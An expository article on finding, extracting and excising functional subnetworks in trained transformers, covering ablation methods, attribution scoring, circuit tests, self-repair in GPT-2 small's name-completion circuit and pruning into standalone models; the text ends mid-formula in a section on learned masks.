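# Extracting and pruning functional subnetworks from trained neural networks

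## What it means to take a subnetwork out of a trained model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights through repeated small corrections on examples, and nobody decides in advance what each one will do. A trained large language model can write Python, translate Finnish and answer questions about viruses, all with the same set of weights. An engineer may want to keep only one of these abilities, or to remove one. Researchers study whether they can find the part of the network behind that ability, called a subnetwork, and cut it out without training a new model from scratch.

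A subnetwork is any subset of a trained network's parts, with the rest switched off or deleted. A mask specifies the subnetwork by listing an on/off setting for each part. Researchers call a subnetwork a circuit when they think it performs one particular task and describe it as parts plus the connections between them. Extraction keeps the subnetwork for a wanted function and discards the rest, while excision deletes the subnetwork for an unwanted function and keeps the rest. Extraction fails if the discarded parts included something necessary for the function. Excision fails if the deleted parts also served other functions, or if the remaining parts can still perform the unwanted one.

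One reason to extract a subnetwork is efficiency. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, point out that a coding assistant has a lot of knowledge it never needs for coding. They also argue that a narrow model may be safer, because it may lack dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological or chemical weapons, and may be easier for people to understand and verify. Excision removes the dangerous knowledge directly and leaves the model general.

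Pruning is the general term for deleting parts of a trained network and reusing the weights that remain. Distillation trains a second, usually smaller network to reproduce the first network's output probabilities, without copying any of its parts. Fine-tuning continues training the same network on chosen data and deletes nothing. Pruning is often followed by recovery training, a brief further round of training to restore a wanted function or test whether an unwanted one is gone.

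### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Most work on circuits describes the steps that follow in the terms of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token's vector is the starting value of a running sum, called the residual stream, which passes through all the layers. A layer has two blocks. The attention block contains several attention heads, each of which copies information from the stream at one token's position to the stream at another's. The MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately and consists of neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies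 the result by a second set of weights. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits, one raw score for every possible next token, and a higher logit means the model gives that token a higher probability.

Heads and MLP blocks all communicate through the stream. Each one reads from it through a linear map and adds its own output back, so an attention block with heads $h_1, h_2, \dots$ changes the stream $x$ to

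$$x + \sum_j h_j(x).$$

Programmers usually implement the attention heads of a layer as one large matrix multiplication, but Elhage and colleagues showed that this is equivalent to independent heads whose outputs are added together. Deleting a head therefore removes one term from a sum, and everything downstream still runs. The same additive structure makes it hard to tell which connections matter. A head's output stays in the residual stream, where every later part can read it, unless a later part cancels it. The architecture thus allows a connection from each part to all the parts after it, without indicating which ones are important.

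One can cut a network at several scales. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) counted the parts of five models with roughly two to four billion weights each. Each model had between 234 and 1,188 parts at the level of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 at the level of single MLP neurons. Cutting a neuron means deleting its incoming and outgoing weights and its bias, the constant added to its input. One can also cut single weights, which is a finer scale still. Another option is to narrow the residual stream by deleting one of its coordinates from every matrix that reads or writes it. However, these coordinates have no special status, because the model behaves exactly as before if the stream and all the matrices that touch it are rotated together.

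### Superposition

None of these parts necessarily corresponds to a single function. Interpretability researchers call a property of the input that a network represents, such as a curve in a picture or a plural noun, a feature, and they usually think of it as a direction in the space of a layer's values. Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, which makes a network harder to cut than one with a single feature per neuron. One explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions. Each feature is then spread across many parts, which it shares with many other features.

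Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect on purpose. They trained very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When most features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When features were rarely active, it represented more of them, but they interfered with each other, so one active feature looked like slight activity in others.

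The five features can be drawn as arrows of length one, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle, with the first along the horizontal axis. When only the first is active, a readout along either neighbouring arrow gives cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and a readout along either of the far arrows gives cos 144° ≈ −0.81. A small negative bias, followed by a function that turns negative values into zero, removes both as long as features seldom occur together. Deleting the vertical dimension leaves the first feature intact, but the second and fifth both shrink to 0.31 and become indistinguishable, as do the third and fourth at −0.81. Deleting one dimension therefore cannot remove just one feature, and in this case it damages four.

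These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and how far the result applies to large models is an open question. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, think the result also applies to the connections, and call the resulting interference between weights a central issue in moving from explaining single examples to explaining a whole model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that fairly few neurons can account for a behaviour. The two positions are compatible, because a small set of neurons may be enough for a task even if each neuron also serves other tasks. In that case, extraction is more likely to succeed than excision.

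### Three ways to switch a part off

Before permanently deleting part of a network, researchers ablate it, which means they replace its output with something uninformative. There are three common replacements.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, as permanent deletion does. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, object that zero is an arbitrary value. If an attention head's output is usually near 5, later parts of the network may rely on that constant, and setting it to zero breaks them even if the head carried no information about the task. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

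Mean ablation replaces a part's output with its average over a reference set of inputs, which amounts to deleting the part and leaving a fixed number in its place. This removes only what varies across the set, so the choice of set determines what is removed. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), which uses mean ablation, repeats three objections to it: the average can put the network in a state that never occurs in ordinary use, it can shift the measured performance unpredictably, and it removes variation that the model may depend on. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, draws replacement values from real inputs instead of averaging them, and was much harder to satisfy in early experiments for the same paper.

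Resample ablation replaces the output of one part of a model with the output that the same part produced on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend it for its precision. Suppose we run a model on "The Louvre is in", save the output of one part, and insert it while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that part handles which landmark is in question. A part that only registers that the sentence is English gives the same output on both prompts, so swapping it changes nothing, and the experiment can't show whether the task needs it. This is a serious limitation for extraction, because the supposedly removed parts still supply everything the two prompts have in common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) therefore treats performance under resample ablation as an upper bound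 on how well the circuit would perform alone.

### Scoring parts one at a time

To choose a cut, one needs a ranking of the parts. The ablation score of a part is the change in loss when that part goes, where the loss $L$ is the error that training minimises. In the notation of Michaud and colleagues, let $\theta$ be all the weights, let $g$ be the group of weights that make up one part, and let $\theta_g^*$ be the weights after setting that group to zero. Over examples $(x,y)$ of the wanted task, the score is

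$$s_g = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(f(x;\theta),y) - L(f(x;\theta_g^*),y)\big]\right|.$$

The simplest pruning method deletes parts in order, lowest score first, until the network is small enough.

Each score needs its own run of the network, and the runs mount up. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, note that on a prompt of 1,024 tokens a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neurons to test, if one counts each neuron separately at each token. The usual shortcut uses the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, which one backward pass through the network gives for all weights at once. Multiply each slope by the distance the weight would travel on its way to zero, add up over the part, and the result is the attribution score:

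$$\hat{s}_g = \Big|\,\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i \, \nabla_i L\,\Big|.$$

Here $\nabla_i L$ is the slope of $L$ with respect to weight $i$. Setting the weight to zero changes it by $-\theta_i$, but the minus sign disappears when we take the absolute value. A single weight of 2 with a slope of 0.05 scores 0.1. For resample ablation, the calculation is the same, except that the difference between the part's two outputs replaces $-\theta_i$. According to Kramár and colleagues, scoring all parts together takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts.

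The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly. A weight at a minimum of the loss therefore scores zero, because the slope there is zero, however sharply the loss rises on either side. Kramár and colleagues found two ways for important parts to get scores near zero. In one, the part feeds into a function that is flat at its current value, as when a head already gives almost all its attention to one token. In the other, a part's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later parts. For example, if the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the true total is 0.10, but a gradient that overstates the indirect effect by a tenth gives an estimate of 0.01. Falsely high scores do little harm because one can check the top-scoring parts by actually ablating them, but parts with falsely low scores are discarded unchecked.

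### Testing a subnetwork

A subnetwork is sufficient if it still performs the task when everything else is ablated. To put a number on this, choose a measure $m$ of performance. Heimersheim and Nanda favour the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one, because parts contribute to it roughly by addition; the same push of +2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. With $M$ for the full network, $C$ for the subnetwork and $\varnothing$ for the network with every part ablated, the score is

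$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

It is 1 when the subnetwork does as well as the full network. It can go above 1 if the ablated parts were lowering the full network's performance.

If a subnetwork is necessary, the full network should fail when the subnetwork is ablated. Since removing any large piece of a network does some damage, Li and Subramani compare the damage with that from removing a random set of parts, equal in number and kind. They measure necessity as the accuracy after the random removal minus the accuracy after removing the subnetwork, divided by the intact network's accuracy. If a model gets 90% of answers right when intact, 75% after the random removal and 30% after the subnetwork is removed, necessity is (75 − 30)/90 = 0.5.

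Keeping a subnetwork alone and removing it from the full model can lead to different conclusions about its importance. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) describes a set of attention heads in a three-billion-parameter Llama model that did very well on several languages when kept alone under zero ablation, yet removing them harmed the full model comparatively little. The paper attributes this to either redundancy or interference from the other heads. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the disagreement with logic gates. If an answer needs both A and B, removing either one breaks it, but restoring only one to a broken network doesn't help. If either A or B is enough, restoring one recovers the answer, but removing only one from the full network has no effect.

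A subnetwork is minimal if it contains no idle parts. Many papers report only what fraction of the network it takes up. Wang and colleagues test each part separately, looking for a case where removing it makes a clear difference, possibly after other parts have been removed. A subnetwork is specific if ablating it harms its own task more than other tasks. Li and Subramani measure this by taking the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated and subtracting the average it loses when other tasks' circuits are ablated. If those losses are 60 and 55 points, the gap is only 5, and the circuit would be a poor target for excision.

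Faithfulness is the hardest to establish. In the strict sense, a subnetwork is faithful only if it works the way the full network does. Many papers use the word for the sufficiency score above, but a subnetwork can match the full network's answers by other means. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) applied standard circuit-finding methods to datasets that mixed two tasks which the model handles by different mechanisms. Each time, the methods returned one circuit that scored about as well on each task as a circuit found for that task alone, so the score did not reveal that the circuit contained two mechanisms.

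### A hidden dependency in numbers

Suppose three parts of a network, A, B and C, add +4, −3 and +1 to the difference between the right answer's logit and the wrong one's. The network answers correctly when the total is positive.

| Parts kept | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 4 − 3 + 1 = 2 | right |
| C | 1 | right |
| A and C | 4 + 1 = 5 | right |
| B and C | −3 + 1 = −2 | wrong |

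When A and B are ablated together, C alone gives the right answer. C therefore passes the sufficiency test, but this does not show that A and B are irrelevant to the task. Suppose A also contributes to some unwanted ability, and an engineer deletes only A, taking the test result to mean that this is safe. The total drops to −2 and the task fails, because A was offsetting B in the intact network. The test did not reveal this because it removed both. This is a hidden dependency, an influence between a removed part and a kept part that the test used to choose the cut did not reveal.

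A finer measure helps only in some cases. Here C alone recovers only half of the full total, which might raise suspicion. But if A's contribution were +3, the intact total would be 1, the same as C gives alone. C would then get a perfect sufficiency score, even though removing only A would still bring the total to −2. Real models contain parts like B. Heimersheim and Nanda describe attention heads that consistently push against the right answer, and warn that a circuit with half of the helpful parts and none of the harmful ones can look complete.

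The remedy is to test many partial cuts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) states the general requirement that every subset of parts that includes the important ones should be sufficient. In this example, a subset is sufficient if the answer stays right. C fails the standard because B and C together give −2. A meets it because the total stays positive whenever A is kept, whatever happens to B and C. A is therefore the most important part, although the joint cut made it look irrelevant. The standard also covers partial ablation. If A's output is scaled by $a$ and B's by $b$, each between 0 and 1, the total is $4a - 3b + 1$. Reducing both scales in step lowers the total from 2 to 1, so it never becomes negative. If $a$ and $b$ are picked independently at random, the answer is wrong one time in six. A deliberate search for the most damaging combination finds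 $a = 0$, $b = 1$.

Kramár and colleagues also identify the responsible part by ablating random subsets and comparing the average result when a given part is ablated with the average when it is kept. When C is always kept and A and B are switched on and off, the total averages 3.5 with A and −0.5 without it, so A's true contribution is 4. The method assumes that contributions add up, but self-repair breaks this assumption because other parts change their contributions after an ablation.

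Ablating A and B one at a time would have been enough in this example, but that test can fail on other networks. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits running in parallel, where removing either one alone changes nothing because the other still does the task. Their completeness test therefore removes the same subset of a proposed circuit's parts from both the circuit and the full network, and checks whether the two still perform alike, for every possible subset. If the proposed circuit includes only one of the two identical circuits, removing all its parts leaves it unable to do the task, while the full network still can. A circuit of 20 parts has more than a million subsets, so nobody tests them all. Wang and colleagues drew some at random, removed whole groups of similar heads, and built other subsets one part at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible.

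## The name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small and the parts that compensate for a cut

One of the most closely studied circuits in a language model supplies the missing name after prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, because John is the one giving the drink. Wang and colleagues called this task indirect object identification and looked for the parts responsible in GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They built test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of them. Their main measure of performance was the margin between the two logits, which averaged 3.56 across all the sentences.

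To find the circuit they developed path patching, a kind of resample ablation limited to chosen connections. Ordinary resample ablation of a head changes the input of every later part that reads it, so one can't tell whether the head affects the answer directly or through another head. Path patching separates these routes:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, and save every head's output both times.
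2. Run the original sentence again with one head's output taken from the copy and all other heads held at their original values. The change can now reach a chosen target, such as the final logits or another head's input, only through the residual stream and the MLP blocks.
3. Save what arrives at the target, insert it in a last run where everything after the target responds freely, and measure the margin.

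Starting at the logits and working backwards, they found 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | record at each token which token came before it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | detect that "John" has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 4 | detect the same thing using the previous-token heads' output |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | carry this signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from John |
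| Name movers | 3 | copy the remaining name, Mary, to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | attend to the same name but lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | copy names to the output mainly when the name movers are gone |

The S-inhibition heads strongly influence the answer. When Wang and colleagues replaced all four heads' outputs with ones that pointed to the wrong name, the margin went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favored John by about as much as it had favored Mary.

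They then tested the 26 heads together by mean-ablating all the others, using averages over sentences with three unrelated names, and the margin was 87% of the full model's. All the MLP blocks stayed in place, so the circuit could not yet run alone. It also passed the minimality test, although some heads changed the margin by only about 1%. It did worse on completeness. Removing random subsets or whole groups of heads from both the circuit and the full model gave small mismatches, but a deliberate search found subsets for which the two margins differed by up to 3.09, nearly the entire original margin.

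A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's margin, while the 26-head circuit missed it by 0.46. But the smaller circuit was much worse at predicting what happens to the full model when whole groups of heads are removed, which a test of sufficiency alone does not measure.

### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, and the margin fell by only 5%, even though these heads have the largest positive direct effect on the answer.

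They repeated path patching on the damaged model and found that other heads had changed their effect on the output. Eight heads outside the known groups now each raised the margin by more than 2%, an admittedly arbitrary threshold, and were labelled backup name movers. Four of them behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and the other two mostly follow John. Of the two negative name movers, one lowered the margin less than before, and the other, head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero), now raised it.

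The model could still complete the name because some heads raised the score for "Mary" more than before and others lowered it less. Wang and colleagues guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so would favor a model that still works when parts are missing.

### Self-repair in other models

Dropout is not necessary for this compensation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without it. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and resample-ablated one attention or MLP layer at a time. They compared the layer's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to the top answer's logit, with its total effect, which is how much the logit falls when later layers can respond to the ablation.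 For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though the ablation also deprives later layers of input and so would be expected to make the total effect at least as large.

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this after the Hydra, which grew new heads. They also found that late MLP layers often lower the logit of the top answer, and lower it less when an attention layer that promotes that answer is ablated. In the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from MLP layers lowering the logit less.

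*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures self-repair when single heads are ablated on ordinary text. It defines self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair occurred for many late heads across several model families. It was usually partial and varied a lot from token to token, and on some tokens the logit rose after the ablation.

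Some of this happens without any other head or neuron responding. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else slightly larger. Let $S$ and $S'$ be the divisors before and after the ablation, and $d$ the head's direct effect. If nothing else changes and the replacement output contributes roughly nothing,

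$$\Delta\text{logit} \approx \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} - \frac{S}{S'}\,d.$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough indication. They recommend avoiding zero ablation in experiments because it changes the size of the stream most. An engineer who permanently deletes a head can't avoid it, because deletion is zero ablation.

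Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to small sets of MLP neurons that partly cancel a head's output in the intact model and stop doing so when the head is removed. The neurons differed between prompts. For one head in a small Pythia model, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to self-repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. They were fairly unconcerned about its effect on circuit discovery, because a few parts usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out when self-repair hides some of their effect. Borderline parts are more likely to be wrongly kept or removed.

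### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is a single explanation after all. An ordinary ablation compares only before and after, so it can't show whether another part switched on or was responding in proportion all along. The researchers therefore varied the strength of the intervention.

Their task was to judge statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one fact. They studied Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with seven to nine billion parameters, and in each they found one or two MLP neurons, the core, that carried 53 to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Setting a core neuron to a value $v$ gives a dose

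$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta},$$

where $m$ is the average of the neuron's values on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its value on the partner minus its value on the statement being tested. At $\lambda = 1$ the neuron is unchanged, at 0 it sits halfway between the two values, and at −1 it takes the partner's value.

Suppose a neuron's value is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, so that $m = 4$ and $\Delta = -4$. Zero ablation on the true statement is then a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron further in the "false" direction than the false statement does. Mean ablation with a reference average of 5 is a dose of +0.5, which leaves half of the signal in place. The dose from resample ablation depends on the other input. Two experimenters who both say they ablated the neuron may therefore have done quite different things to it. Even mean ablation reached doses as large as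 5.1 in magnitude for some pairs, because a small $\Delta$ makes the fraction large.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later part $r$ contributed to the verdict at each dose. To do this they replaced the part's output with its output on the partner statement, under a matching dose, and recorded how much the margin between the right and wrong verdict fell. They propose that this contribution follows a straight line:

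$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the part's contribution when the core carries no signal, and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed slope. A part with a positive slope is a relay, which passes on the core's signal. A part with a negative slope is a counterweight, whose contribution gets smaller as the core's signal gets stronger.

One neuron in layer 31 of Mistral has an own contribution of about −0.39 and a slope of about −0.40. It therefore lowers the margin for the right verdict by 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 at dose 0, and has almost no effect at dose −1. If ablating the core happens to bring the dose to 0, the neuron still lowers the margin, but by 0.40 less than before. Someone who sees its contribution rise may conclude that it is compensating for the loss.

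Of 81 later parts that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. These were mostly single MLP neurons, along with some components of attention heads. Of these 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, but the ratio partly reflects Ahmad and colleagues' choice of parts whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. They fitted lines at doses 1, 0 and −1, which predicted the responses at ±0.5 with a median error of 9% of each part's range. Changes in normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked.

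The count of 68 doesn't show that 68 parts respond linearly, because a part qualified by having a clear slope, whether or not its response was straight. The test doses lay between the fitted ones, where a quadratic curve, or interpolating between neighbouring measurements, predicted the results better than the line did. The linear law holds only approximately, and only between −1 and 1. Beyond full inversion the responses level off, and only ten of the 68 parts stay on their lines. The zero ablation at −2 in the example above would fall outside this range. Still, there is good evidence that the parts respond gradually, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they stay idle until the core fails.

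The same experiment on GPT-2 small used two of the name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, as the core and swapped the names in the sentence. Ten heads of the name-completion circuit sit in later layers, where the swap can affect them. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest was 10.7, the negative name mover that changed sign in the 2022 study. Its slope was −0.89, seven times as steep as the next. The other negative name mover's response was curved but became nearly straight once Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 along with the core. The remaining two, both backup heads, did not measurably respond.

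### Backups or counterweights

In excision, deleting a true backup completes the removal, because the backup supports the unwanted behaviour after the core is gone. But a counterweight like the Mistral neuron still opposes the behaviour at dose 0, so deleting it would make the behaviour stronger. An engineer who deletes every part that changed after the first cut could therefore restore some of the unwanted behaviour. In extraction, leaving out the counterweights should preserve the function but make the answers more confident. That could be a drawback, since Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads protect the model from being confidently wrong.

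If compensation comes from an opposition that is always present, one can also look for it before cutting anything. Ahmad and colleagues compared the weights the core uses to write to the residual stream with the weights later parts use to read from it. The slope tended to be steeper when the two were better aligned, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But the weights did not predict the slope's sign, so distinguishing a counterweight from a relay still requires an experiment.

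Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, defend the older view that GPT-2 small has dormant backup heads. On their prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they froze the backup heads at their original outputs, the margin fell by roughly another 0.6, so the heads' response had been keeping the margin up. Normalisation doesn't explain this response, since the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance when Gong and colleagues held the normalisation fixed.

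The paper's own numbers make it doubtful that the backup heads are "dormant", though. As a group, they already contributed 0.57 before the cut, and their contribution grew as more name movers were removed, as it would in a proportional response. This is compatible with negative slopes, because a counterweight can still contribute positively in the intact model if its own term is large enough.

Yet released opposition can't fully explain the compensation in GPT-2 small. Once a constant replaces the name movers' outputs, they carry no information about which name is right. If the model still answers Mary, that information must be reaching the output by another route, and the backup heads can provide one. The dose experiment gives little evidence about the heads best suited to this. Of the four backup heads that most resembled name movers in the 2022 study, one is in the same layer as the core,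 so the swap can't affect it. Two did not measurably respond, and the fourth had the smallest slope of the seven. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out parts that really do switch on. The most likely explanation is a mixture, in which 10.7 opposes the answer less while other heads copy the name from information that was available all along.

Importance scores from the intact model are poor predictors of which parts will matter after a cut. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant part on every such score. They suggest measuring each candidate's ablation effect twice, with the main parts present and with them removed, and ranking candidates by how much the effect grows. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a random backup head above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact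 model. The figure fell to 40% when three other heads that did similar damage were removed instead, so the second measurement has to be made after the actual cut. The method worked less well in twelve tests on other groups of heads and other prompts, where its average rank correlation with directly measured repair was only 0.12.

### A circuit with no compact backup

Some functions do not survive a cut like this. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models choose between living and non-living continuations. For example, "engineer" fits after "The bridge was inspected by the", while "storm" fits after "The bridge was flooded by the". They ranked the connections between parts in GPT-2 small and three models with three to four billion parameters, then kept the smallest set that recovered at least 85% of the full model's preference. That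 set contained 1.7% of the connections in Qwen and 7 to 13% in the other models.

Ablating only the 20 highest-ranked connections brought the score below 0.1 in all four models, where a score of 1 would match the full model. The most damaging of the other sets of 20 tested left a score of 0.58. After the entire circuit was removed, a search of the remaining connections found no replacement that scored above 0.0004.

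This second search adds less evidence than it seems to, because with the top 20 connections ablated, everything else in the network together already scored less than 0.06, so there was no working backup left to find. Punzo and colleagues also point out that the search could miss a backup spread over very many connections. The ablation was also harsher than in the name-mover experiment. Punzo and colleagues replaced each connection's value with its value on the partner sentence, which corresponds to a dose of −1 and pushes towards the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which Ahmad and colleagues place near dose 0 on average for the name movers they tested.

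Where the cut is made probably matters too. The name movers act at the end of the computation, and other heads can still read the information they used. In the animacy circuit, by contrast, one of the most important connections runs from the input into the first MLP block, and cutting it removes the same information from every later part. Within the name-completion circuit, too, removing three name movers reduced the margin by 5%, while misdirecting the four S-inhibition heads before them reversed the answer. Rushing and Nanda also note informally that previous-token and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair.

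This favours excising a function where the information enters the network rather than where the answer comes out. The drawback is that early parts tend to serve many functions. The first MLP block was also the only one whose removal by itself spoiled name completion in GPT-2 small, so cutting out the model's information about animacy there would probably damage many other functions.

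## Turning a circuit into a model that runs alone

Wang and colleagues' 26 heads explain how GPT-2 small completes the name, but those heads can't run on their own. The tests kept the entire network in memory, and every head outside the circuit still computed its output before extra code replaced it with an average. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, observe that the usual techniques for finding a circuit don't produce anything usable on its own. A network patched this way is as large as the original and slower because of the extra code.

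Deleting everything outside a known circuit doesn't work either, and García-Carrasco and colleagues report disastrous results. One reason is that a circuit relies on parts of the model that aren't specific to its task. For example, GPT-2 small's circuit for completing acronyms uses information about word positions that arrives through heads outside the circuit. When all the prompts share a template, the positions are always the same, so mean or resample ablation preserves this information, and the dependency stays hidden until the heads are deleted.

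### Deleting parts without retraining

García-Carrasco and colleagues cut GPT-2 small down to one task at a time without any further training. They treated each of its 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks as one part, and measured how far the cut model's predictions had drifted from the original's with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If the full model gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$ and the cut model gives it $q(v)$, the divergence is

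$$\text{KL} = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

It is zero when the two agree. If the full model gives Mary 0.9 and John 0.1, and the cut model gives them 0.8 and 0.2, it is about 0.037. The algorithm makes one pass through the network:

1. Start in the last layer and ablate one head, using either zero or the head's average over a set of sample prompts.
2. On a second set of prompts, measure how much this raises the KL divergence, with all earlier deletions still in force.
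3. If the rise is below a threshold α, delete the head for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. After the last head in the layer, do the same for the MLP block if MLP blocks may go, then move one layer down.

Each test runs on the network as pruned so far, so a part that became important because of an earlier deletion gets a high score. Rankings taken from the intact model lack this advantage. However, α limits only the damage from each step, and nothing limits the total damage across the 156 steps.

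Mean ablation replaces the deleted part with a constant vector, which takes almost no storage compared with the part's weights. A head in GPT-2 small has 4 × 768 × 64 = 196,608 weights, and an MLP block has 2 × 768 × 3,072, or about 4.7 million.

They tested three tasks for which researchers had already worked out a circuit by hand. One was name completion, with a single sentence template. Another was predicting the last letter of a three-letter acronym, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CE". The third was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with any two digits above 32. These are the results with mean ablation, averaged over five runs:

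| Task | MLP blocks | Parameters removed | Accuracy | Change from full model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | all kept | 32.88% | 99.92% | +9.28 |
| Acronyms | may be deleted | 63.70% | 78.64% | −12.00 |
| Names | all kept | 28.66% | 100% | +2.93 |
| Names | may be deleted | 72.31% | 96.53% | −1.73 |
| Later year | all kept | 32.65% | 100% | 0 |
| Later year | may be deleted | 82.77% | 99.84% | −0.08 |

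All the heads together hold only a third of the weights counted here, so a 32.88% removal means that 142 of the 144 heads are gone. Almost everything removed beyond a third has to come from MLP blocks. When MLP blocks could also be deleted, the cut models ran in 12 to 17% of the original time.

The percentages exclude the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits, which García-Carrasco and colleagues regard as lookup tables. GPT-2 small has about 124 million parameters, some 85 million of them in heads and MLP blocks. Removing 82.77% of those 85 million shrinks the whole model by about 56%.

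Zero ablation did much worse. On acronyms, it removed at most about 20% of the parameters before accuracy collapsed. On the later-year task, accuracy rose to 100% again when nearly the whole network had been removed, probably because the model always answered "99", which is never wrong when no start year in the data ends in 99. This failure would show up in the KL divergence but doesn't show up in accuracy.

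The mean-ablated models also differ from the circuits found by hand. The small name-completion model contained only about 36% of the known heads, although it included very few heads from outside the circuit. García-Carrasco and colleagues suggest that some of the missing heads contribute little and that a constant can replace others. The second explanation depends on the prompts sharing one template. The positions of the names then never change, so an average can hold the position information the task requires. The cut model will therefore probably work only on sentences of that form. The experiments covered one small model, prompts of fixed length and one-token answers.

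They also trained small transformers from scratch to reproduce GPT-2's logits. With only a few hundred training examples, those similar in size to the cut models reached only 2 to 13% on names and acronyms. The comparison shows that extraction needs little data, but it doesn't test how well distillation would work with plenty of data.

### Learning the mask

A one-pass search never reconsiders a part it has deleted. The alternative is to adjust all the on/off settings together by gradient descent. An on/off setting has no gradient to follow, so researchers usually replace each one with a gate that can take any value between 0 and 1 during training, then round it at the end.

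Cao, Sanh and Rush used such gates in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) to test what a pretrained language model already contains. Instead of training a second network to read information from the model, their method, subnetwork probing, looks for a subset of the model's weights that performs the task. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) uses the same method and writes out the gate. Each weight $i$ gets a trainable number $\theta_i$. In every training step the computer draws a random $u_i$ between 0 and 1 and sets

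$$s_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log\frac{u_i}{1-u_i} + \theta_i\Big)\right), \qquad z_i = \min\big(1, \max(0,\ 1.2\,s_i - 0.1)\big).$$

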